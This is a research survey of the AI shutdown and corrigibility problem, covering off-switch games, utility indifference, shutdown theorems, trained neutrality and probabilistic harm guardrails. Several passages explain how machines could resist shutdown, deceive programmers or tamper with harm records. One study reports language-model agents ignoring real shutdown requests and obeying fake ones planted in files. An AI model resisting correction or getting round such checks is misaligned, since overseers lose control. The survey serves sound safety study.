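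Carey concludes that obedience should rest on weaker assumptions. Checking that one small module works is easier than checking a complete set of beliefs about what people might want, and some critics think nobody could ever write down such a set. Later work supports the emphasis on uncertainty but does not remove the difficulty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the machine might hold and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfect, a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about human preferences. It warns against building AI on machine learning models that estimate those preferences without measuring how uncertain the estimate is.

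A machine that is uncertain about human preferences may still resist shutdown by a perfectly rational human if the two see different things. For example, suppose a machine wants to install a software update. Only the machine knows whether the tests went well, and only the human knows whether the office is busy or closed. In each case, the two possibilities are equally likely. The update is worth 10 points if the office is closed. If the office is busy, it is worth 6 points after good tests and −20 after bad ones.

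If the machine always asks, the human refuses whenever the office is busy, because the average of 6 and −20 is negative. The average result is 5 points. If the machine installs the update without asking after good tests and asks only after bad ones, the average rises to 6.5 points, because the human knows that a request means bad tests and refuses only when refusal is right. The best arrangement has the machine bypass the human half the time, even though both want the same thing and reason perfectly.

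*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine designed to serve human preferences can still bypass its off switch when it has evidence the human lacks. It also proves that obvious remedies can backfire. For example, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less often. In a simple case, the human would lose nothing by seeing the machine's evidence, but a very capable system may rely on evidence that nobody can follow. It would then bypass people for their own good, as its designers intended, and people would lose control.

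The off-switch game treats humanity as one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people with different preferences. It shows that impossibility theorems about voting apply, so people may have reason to mislead the machine about what they want. They have less reason to do so if they must demonstrate their preferences by making choices that affect them. A machine that serves all of humanity must also decide whose shutdown orders to follow.

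### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treated the design of AI systems that accept correction as a research goal in its own right. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and keeps these properties when it changes itself or builds other systems.

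"Corrigibility" rejects simply adding penalties for deception, because a machine with a reason to mislead its programmers would search for ways to do so that the definition of deception omits. The paper compares such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The goal is instead to build a machine with no reason to resist correction.

To make the problem manageable, they study a machine with a shutdown button. It takes an action, the programmers press the button or don't, and the machine takes a second action. They look for a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, under which the machine will:

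1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent people from pressing it;
3. not try to get it pressed;
4. make sure that any system it builds also obeys shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

A machine that is scored on normal work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and on shutting down if somebody does, can have a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and the chance that someone presses the button is one half. The machine expects 6 points. If it can give up 1 point to deceive the programmers and lower that chance to 10%, it expects 8.2 points, so it deceives them. If shutting down were worth 20 points, the machine would give up a point to get the button pressed. Only a value close to 10 avoids both problems, and the right value changes whenever the score the machine expects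 from normal work changes.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested a way to keep the two values equal. Armstrong imagined a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. The AI can respond by taking control of the explosives or of the person, unless it is indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues write this as a correction f that the machine receives along with its shutdown score:

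> f = (expected score from normal work if nobody presses the button) − (expected score from shutting down if somebody does).

In the example with 10 and 2 points, f is 8, so the machine expects 10 points whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that in their three-step model such a machine shuts down when someone presses the button, and will not give up any points to change the chance that someone does. Until the button is pressed, it acts like a machine that is certain nobody will press it.

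Because of this last property, a machine that writes software for heavy building machinery will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey shutdown commands. It also has a reason to "manage the news" by getting its button pressed when things go badly. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin scores 5 points on average. Now suppose the machine can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score from normal work, given that nobody presses the button, is 10. The correction raises the score after tails to 10 as well, so the machine builds the arm. In a more serious case, it might do something destructive after every bad result to make people shut it down.

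Utility indifference therefore satisfies the first and last requirements and fails the fourth. It stops the machine from spending resources to influence the button in ordinary ways, but not from doing so through schemes like the arm. Soares and colleagues also assume someone can define a proper shutdown. A machine halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping all its equipment at once. They concluded that the problem remained wide open.

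### Theorems on the shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that the difficulty does not depend on utility functions. He considers a machine that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. In the first of three theorems, he proves that a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause the press. The theorem requires six conditions on the machine's preferences, most of them very mild. For example, a machine that prefers X to Y must also prefer a higher chance of X.

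The second theorem shows that a useful machine will usually have such a preference. Consider a machine that discovers facts and prefers to discover more of them. It can run for a short or a long time and discover between zero and five facts in either case. Suppose it doesn't care whether it discovers three facts in a short run or two in a long one. It prefers a long run with three facts to a long run with two, so it must also prefer the first of these to the short run, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six.

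According to the third theorem, a machine that will sacrifice some results now for better results later will, in some cases, also sacrifice results now to influence the shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Patience and careful discrimination make a machine useful, so these theorems describe a trade-off between usefulness and accepting shutdown.

One of the conditions is that the machine doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of tampering. Developers could try to train an aversion to tampering, but Thornley doubts they could be confident of success, because "tampering" is a complicated idea and nobody can yet check how strongly or generally a system has learned the aversion.

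Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, answers that the theorems leave out the effect of asking a machine to shut down. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine with some concern for people may likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that something is badly wrong, as in the off-switch game. Thorstad accepts that machines will not always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that a machine would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He concludes that the theorems support fears of catastrophe only with further assumptions about what machines will care about.

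Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) about the rewards a system might learn. They assume that the system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. By swapping rewards between states, as Turner and colleagues did, they show that most of these functions would lead a patient system to avoid shutdown in a new situation with many states it could keep returning to. Thorstad replies that training also shapes behaviour in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one.

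Thorstad's objections are strong against using the theorems alone to predict disaster. They are weaker as a reason to stop looking for solutions, because the systems people would most need to shut down are those whose concern for human wishes has failed. Thornley wants to plan for the case in which developers have tried and failed both to align a system and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

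### Machines without preferences about when they stop

The second theorem assumes that the machine can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping this assumption. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, although they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Such preferences are incomplete. A machine could likewise have preferences between runs of the same length but never between runs of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". Here "preference" refers only to behaviour, and a machine with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

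Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions, leads a machine to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose a machine earns money for its user and will be shut down early or late. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it earns 4 if shut down early or 10 if shut down late, and the chance of early shutdown is 90%. It can spend 1 to block the button, which cuts that chance to 10% and its earnings to 3 or 9.

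An ordinary maximiser weights each result by its probability. Leaving the button alone is then worth 4.6 and blocking it is worth 8.4, so it blocks the button. A machine of Thornley's kind adds up the results without weighting them. It gets 4 + 10 = 14 for leaving the button alone and 3 + 9 = 12 for blocking it, so it leaves the button alone. It behaves like a person who is certain they cannot change their chance of dying at any moment.

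This reasoning doesn't depend on the machine having good goals. A POST machine that cared only about paperclips would not give anything up to avoid shutdown. But the argument works only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the machine. If an action improved the result for every run length and happened to disable the button, the machine would take it by the same reasoning. Thornley limits the proposal to accepting shutdown, leaving out other parts of corrigibility such as repairing safety measures.

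People have also worried that a machine with incomplete preferences might accept a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free, and might complete its preferences to prevent this. Thornley replies that the machine can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but for safety it matters only that a machine can do it.

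To train POST, developers put an agent in the same situation repeatedly, give it less reward each time it repeats a run length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, so it can vary its choices only by choosing at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using simple agents that collect coins in a small grid, where pressing a button gives them more time. They proved that the best policy under this reward chooses between run lengths with equal probability and collects as many coins as possible in each.

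Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. With their settings and a choice of two run lengths, an agent that had chosen the long run four times in a row would earn 81% of the normal reward for choosing it again and 123% for choosing the short run. They trained networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 they had not seen. The networks scored about 0.75 on neutrality, where 1 means an even choice between two lengths. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available in the run length they chose than networks trained with an ordinary reward. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96 on neutrality, which corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38, and always picked the best option for the length it chose.

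A later summary of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds a test closer to the real concern, in which language models could give something up to influence when they would be shut down. Training cut the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is encouraging because the models had not seen this kind of question in training. But a system that interferes with its shutdown in a quarter of cases would be unacceptable if the consequences could be permanent.

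Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. If pressing the button let an agent collect a hundred coins instead of one, a perfectly neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time. It would also get full marks for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare its coins only with the most it could have collected in the time it chose. They know about this gap, but chose the measure because an agent that always preferred more time would be liable to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that such agents need not behave so erratically in the wider world, where actions usually change only the odds of a shutdown. But they would still give up nothing to keep running, even when the extra time would help their users a great deal.

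### Putting obedience first

Other researchers give the machine complete preferences but rank obedience above everything else. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with an impossibility result. The machine can shut down, which earns zero reward for ever, or tamper with its reward so that it is always high. Some catastrophic states also earn a positive reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward of this kind can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every such environment. Much of this conclusion follows from the assumption that some catastrophic states earn more reward than shutdown.

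Nayebi's alternative adds up five separate scores, with weights that fall in this order:

1. waiting for human permission;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

The weights have to be far enough apart. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, and every irreversible action incurs at least half of the largest possible penalty for such actions, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 are sufficient. Waiting scores +73 and acting without permission scores −73, a difference of 146 points. Truthfulness, caution and the task can together offset at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 of those points, so the machine always waits.

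Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, every best policy under these weights waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and otherwise does the task as well as possible. This holds whatever the human and the machine can each see, so the machine in the software-update example would always ask, even if asking lowered the average result from 6.5 points to 5. Although the weighted sum is itself a single number, it avoids the impossibility result because it rewards waiting directly. The theorem therefore mainly confirms that the other terms in the sum never outweigh that reward.

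The difficulty is therefore in learning the five scores. Nayebi proves that if the learned scores and the machine's planning are slightly wrong, the chance of a violation in one round is at most a constant times the error. With the weights above, the constant is about 3, so a combined error of 0.01 points allows a 3% chance of violation. Over thirty independent rounds, the chance of at least one violation could reach about 60%. Wider gaps between the weights would lower the bound if the errors stayed the same size. But the bound depends on the largest error across all possible situations, including ones no developer has thought of. Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to machines that copy themselves, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine modified by an attacker will ever violate the requirements.

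Nayebi shows that a corrigible machine can still do harm on average. The proof rules this out by assuming that the overseer always stops the machine when the available evidence indicates that stopping is better, and that shutdown is not itself harmful.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects these ideas to assistance games. It treats shutdown as part of what the human communicates and adds an on-or-off instruction to each of the machine's possible acts. Non-Archimedean utilities rank goods so that no amount of a lesser good can make up for losing a greater one. Nayebi achieves a similar effect with large but finite weights.

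### How language models respond to shutdown requests

Current language models were not built to any of these designs, but researchers can test whether they stop when asked. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recorded sessions of AI agents working on software tasks, then collected the agent's next response. The six kinds of request included a direct order, a cancelled task and a warning about the computing budget. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

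Across seven models and 63,000 tests, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. These rates varied widely between models. The table gives results for the command-line tasks, including tests in which the agents could not check the request and tests in which a fake request was hidden in a file they read.

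| Model | Did not stop when it could check the request | Did not stop when it could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

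Several models that stopped reliably for unsigned requests also stopped for fake ones, while Fable 5 and Qwen resisted the fakes but often ignored real requests they couldn't check. In the theory, the right people always control the shutdown button, but in practice attackers can easily disable a system that stops for anyone who asks.

Signing the requests did not prevent every failure. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Many failing agents gave no reason and kept working. Those that gave reasons often said that the task came first, that they had nearly finished, or that the request looked suspicious. After one budget warning, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These explanations look more like persistence with an assigned task than a drive for self-preservation,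 though an agent's explanation is not proof of what caused its behaviour.

The tests cover only part of the shutdown problem. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' goals also came from the task, so the results are little evidence of how a system with harmful goals of its own would behave. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other models rated how much the scenarios looked like tests, and scored the programming tasks above 0.9 even before the shutdown request appeared, compared with 0.43 for the developer sessions.

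### The change of course at MIRI

MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work on corrigibility, presented it as a new problem area in "Friendly AI" research, the institute's name for designing safe superintelligent systems. According to the paper it announced, failure to achieve corrigibility seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology".

In 2017 the institute began a new research programme, much of which it kept private, and at the end of 2020 it announced that the effort had largely failed. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and one of Soares's co-authors on corrigibility, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs in an article in *Time*. Early in 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2025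 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

The institute's leaders judged that nobody was likely to solve the shutdown problem before developers built systems that needed a solution, although the institute had not proved that no solution exists. In the constrained control problem, that judgment leaves only the option of not building those systems. Thornley, Nayebi and others have kept working on the mathematics, and they made much of their progress after the institute changed course.

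## Cautious agents and guardrails that estimate the chance of harm

Some safety strategies limit how far a system can depart from behaviour that people already trust, or block any action that seems too likely to cause harm. These strategies need neither a full account of what people value nor a machine that has learned to accept shutdown, but people still have to supply something, such as examples of trusted behaviour, a mentor or a description of the harm.

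### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, an agent that pursues a goal without pushing it to the extreme. Taylor's example of the danger was a system told to win money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which is a trusted way of choosing actions at random, such as copying a random trade from the records of human traders. It then takes three steps:

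1. It ranks the possible actions by how well they serve its goal.
2. It keeps the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in the proportions that the base distribution gives them.

When q is 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes to choose the best action that the base distribution contains. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so for any kind of harm,

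> expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

Suppose one in a million of the traders' trades would cause a crash, and q is 0.01. In the worst case, all the dangerous trades rank in the most profitable 1%, where they make up one trade in ten thousand, and that is the quantilizer's chance of causing a crash. An ordinary maximiser would cause a crash every time if the most profitable trade were dangerous. The bound covers every kind of harm, so nobody has to list the dangerous actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

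An unsafe base distribution makes the guarantee useless. If one trade in a hundred would cause a crash, the bound for q = 0.01 is 100%, which is no protection. To keep the risk of a single choice below a cap ε, q must be at least the base distribution's risk divided by ε. With a base risk of one in a million and a cap of one in 100,000, q can be as low as 0.1. With the same base risk, no quantilizer can guarantee Price's figure of one in ten million, because even copying the base distribution would exceed it.

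*Embedded Agency* therefore raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Records of human behaviour are the obvious source, but people want advanced AI partly to do things that no human has done. Nobody has tested a distribution that includes many such plans.

The bound applies to each choice separately, so it weakens over a sequence of choices. If an agent quantilizes each of six steps in turn with q = 0.1, a harmful six-step plan can become up to a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The bound then gives no protection against a plan that the base distribution would produce one time in a million. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but it has to accept a plan drawn at random from the best tenth.

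*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it would restrict an agent's planning on harmless tasks too. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues, who found that short-sighted training, combined with feedback on whether each step deserved approval, could stop language-model agents from cheating through several coordinated steps.

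### Agents that plan for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply caution to an agent's beliefs about the world. Theirs is a Bayesian agent with a list of possible world models. At every step:

1. The agent takes the most probable world models until they cover more than a fixed share β of its belief, say 95%.
2. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward in whichever of these worlds is worst for that policy. It prefers the policy with the best worst case.
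3. It draws a world model and a guess about its mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would earn clearly more in that world than the worst case from step 2, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Suppose a chemical plant earns 0.6 with its usual settings. The agent is 94% sure that a new setting would earn 0.9, and thinks there is a 6% chance that it would destroy the plant and earn nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward would try the new setting, because its expected reward is about 0.85. With β at 95%, the pessimistic agent has to include the bad world among those it considers, and there the new setting earns nothing, so it keeps the usual settings.

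Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, such as the release of a toxic gas. One possible model of the world matches the true world exactly until the gas is released, after which reward is zero forever. Until the release, all the evidence fits this model as well as it fits the truth, so the model never becomes less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent always considers this model, so releasing the gas has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

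Let w be the probability that the agent first gave to the true world, and c the probability of the twin relative to the truth. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

> (1 − β) / (c × w).

If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be 0.9999999 to bring this chance down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the agent learns which world it is in. If that raised w nearly to 1, a β of 0.99999 would be enough.

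Designers don't have to define the catastrophe or recognise it when it happens. Pessimism also weakens the agent's incentive to seize power, since in the worst case an unprecedented takeover would be worthless to it. The agent can still be useful, because its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and its chance of asking for help falls to zero. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

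The agent is just as cautious about welcome events, because the first cure for a disease also has a twin world in which everything goes wrong afterwards. If β is high enough to rule out a complicated catastrophe, the agent will also avoid causing simpler events for the first time and leave them to the mentor. The theorem doesn't cover harms that have already happened once, or the mentor's own mistakes. Cohen and Hutter found no way to run a powerful agent like this, because weighing so many possible worlds takes too much computation. They also have no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor.

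### Why staying close to an imitation of people can fail

Developers of language models already use a constraint that resembles quantilization. They train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the predictive model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. If p is the agent's probability of taking an action and b is the predictive model's, the divergence is the average of ln(p/b) over the actions the agent takes. An agent that always does something the predictive model does one time in 1,000 has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 4.6 nats from its base distribution.

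A limit on divergence would be strong protection if developers could measure divergence from people's actual behavior. Any chance of doing something that people never do would make the divergence infinite, so no finite budget would allow it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection can disappear when the base is a prediction of what people would do. In a new situation, a careful predictor can't be certain that people would never take some action, so it gives the action a small probability, which the agent can exploit. If the predictor gives a probability of one in 1,000 to something no human would do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it 10% of the time.

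Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about human behaviour and favours simpler ones. The proof uses a twin again, this time of the humans:

1. One hypothesis is that people behave as they always have until some event happens for the first time, and from then on do whatever maximises the agent's reward.
2. The record of human behaviour cannot contradict this hypothesis before the event happens.
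3. The hypothesis is only slightly longer to state than the true one if the event and the goal are easy to describe. If it takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the true hypothesis.
4. After the event, the agent acts on this hypothesis. That costs about 14 nats in total, however long the agent keeps doing it.

More data barely helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

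They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The unmodified model played the student and was also the base model for the constraint, which limited the agent's divergence from it to 20 nats over the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing at all. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, and staying silent after that added almost none.

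An agent with a 10-nat budget did the same less consistently. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, it could only greatly favour behaviour that the base model would produce at least once in roughly 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations are repeatedly silent even that often. Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the base model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Silences made up at least as large a share of longer conversations with the same total budget, so developers should limit the total divergence and not just the average per word. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty with little divergence from it, but not that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the theory also requires.

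Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one hypothesis is that a driver would brake 90% of the time and swerve 10%, and another is that the driver would brake 60%, swerve 30% and accelerate 10%. The imitator brakes 60% of the time, swerves 10%, never accelerates, and asks the driver the other 30%. As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action. A budget measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people it imitates.

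The chance that this imitator asks for help falls to zero over time, but nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a handful of separately trained models where a catastrophe is possible, since none of them might represent a plausible hypothesis that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass people.

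### Guardrails that bound the chance of harm

Engineers can check each action an agent proposes instead of constraining the agent itself, using a guardrail that estimates the chance that the action causes harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a guardrail should act when it doesn't know which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's.

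Suppose three theories fit the data to different degrees:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 1% |
| C | 2% | 40% |

The average prediction is just under 1%, so a guardrail that used it with a 5% threshold would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues proved two more cautious bounds. For data drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the bound is the chance of harm predicted by the theory with the highest product of its probability and its predicted harm. Here that is theory C, so the guardrail blocks the action. Once there is enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than this bound, but the theorem doesn't say how much data is enough.

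Their other bound drops the assumption of independent data, which rarely holds when an agent's own actions affect what it sees. The guardrail uses the highest prediction among a set of plausible theories. The set includes a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With α at 1%, the set includes theory C and the guardrail blocks the action, but raising α to 5% excludes C and the guardrail allows the action.

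For the bound to hold at all times with probability 1 − δ, α must be less than δ multiplied by the probability that the guardrail initially assigned to the true theory. If that initial probability was one in a thousand and designers want 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100,000. The guardrail must then consider many unlikely theories, some of which may predict disaster from harmless actions.

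Like Kosoy's agent, the guardrail needs a list of theories that includes the true one, and must be able to calculate the probability of each. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a problem small enough to meet both conditions. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent chose among ten actions with uncertain payoffs. A payoff above a certain limit set off an explosion and ended the game, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety.

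Over 10,000 games, the cautious guardrail with a very small α blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large α, it let through many dangerous actions. Values in between gave results similar to those from averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So the bound made a guardrail safe mainly by making it very strict.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%. An agent that took an action with a 10% risk of death in each of 25 rounds would die 93% of the time. The threshold for each action would have to be about 0.04% to keep the risk over the whole game below 1%.

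Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm, much like the card in front of the camera. One theory is that the record shows harm whenever harm occurs, and another defines harm as whatever the record shows. The theories make the same predictions until the record fails, so earlier data cannot separate them. A guardrail that averages over the theories might follow the wrong one, but a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both under consideration. If the first theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

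### Scientist AI

Bengio has since developed this approach at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal where he is co-president and scientific director. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI, which separates predicting what will happen from trying to make something happen. Its central component, the predictor, takes a question and some context and returns a probability. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release the answer and carries out any actions.

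Before training, a program rewrites the source material to distinguish facts from claims. If someone writes on a website that the Earth is flat, the training data records that the claim appeared there in a given year. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements count as facts. To explain why somebody made a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to make the predictor explain human writing, including writing about people's goals and fears, without imitating it.

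The predictor is trained with a loss that is zero only when its answers match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed body of data. No part of training may reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance.

The rule forbids the common practice of trying several versions of a system and keeping the one that gets the best results in use. Under that practice, a predictor of bank runs might score well by announcing runs that its own announcements cause. The rule still allows the predictor to learn to answer questions about what would happen if it made such an announcement. Later training can include the real consequences as ordinary data, but not as a reward.

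Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical version of the rule, in which training must treat equally likely futures alike. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the predictor's forecasts influence which way it moves. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically cannot steer the point towards a target on the right any more than towards its mirror image on the left. It could still steer the point towards the centre, so symmetry rules out only some goals.

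### The harmful event and the threshold

People choose the harmful event and can describe it in ordinary language. In one of the paper's examples, the system has taken actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. The predictor is supposed to give some weight to every reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous description. Bengio and colleagues admit that writing a description that holds up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect one is adequate here because only the guardrail uses it, and training gives the predictor no incentive to find its loopholes.

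The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely the harmful event is if the system releases an answer, and how likely it is if the system gives no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds from releasing it reaches a threshold α, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). This α is different from the one that selects plausible theories.

| Chance of harm if the system says nothing | Chance of harm if it answers | Increase in log-odds |
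|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the first two answers and allow the third, although the third adds by far the most risk. When harm is rare, log-odds mostly measure relative increases, so the guardrail is strict about harms that are otherwise very unlikely but doesn't cap the total chance of catastrophe.

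Small increases can also add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases accumulated, odds of one in a million would rise to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. Their argument assumes that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that limit, which designers would have to check for each use.

### The arguments for accuracy and safety

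According to the accuracy argument, with enough data and computing power, the predictor's answers approach the Bayesian posterior and confident mistakes become rare. Part of this follows mathematically from the choice of objective. But the argument also depends on training converging for the kinds of question people will ask, and on sentences written as facts keeping their intended meaning where the data consists almost entirely of claims. Bengio and colleagues give informal arguments for these assumptions and suggest ways to test them. Even a predictor that matches the posterior can be wrong about the world if its data is poor.

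If the predictor did converge and the ideal version met the limit, the guarded system would eventually become safe. The main theorem concerns imperfectly trained predictors. Such a predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than the limit for the whole deployment.

The safety argument starts from the observation that some harms require many coordinated errors. A predictor that helped an AI system escape from human oversight would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in ways that fitted together. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare among all those with a similar loss, and that consequence-invariant training has no reason to favour them. They group predictors into bands by loss and prove that

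> Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because it averages over the bands. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and nobody can calculate either of them directly in practice. To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. For this to happen, the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 important messages to each user. If 1% of predictors in a band made each such error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

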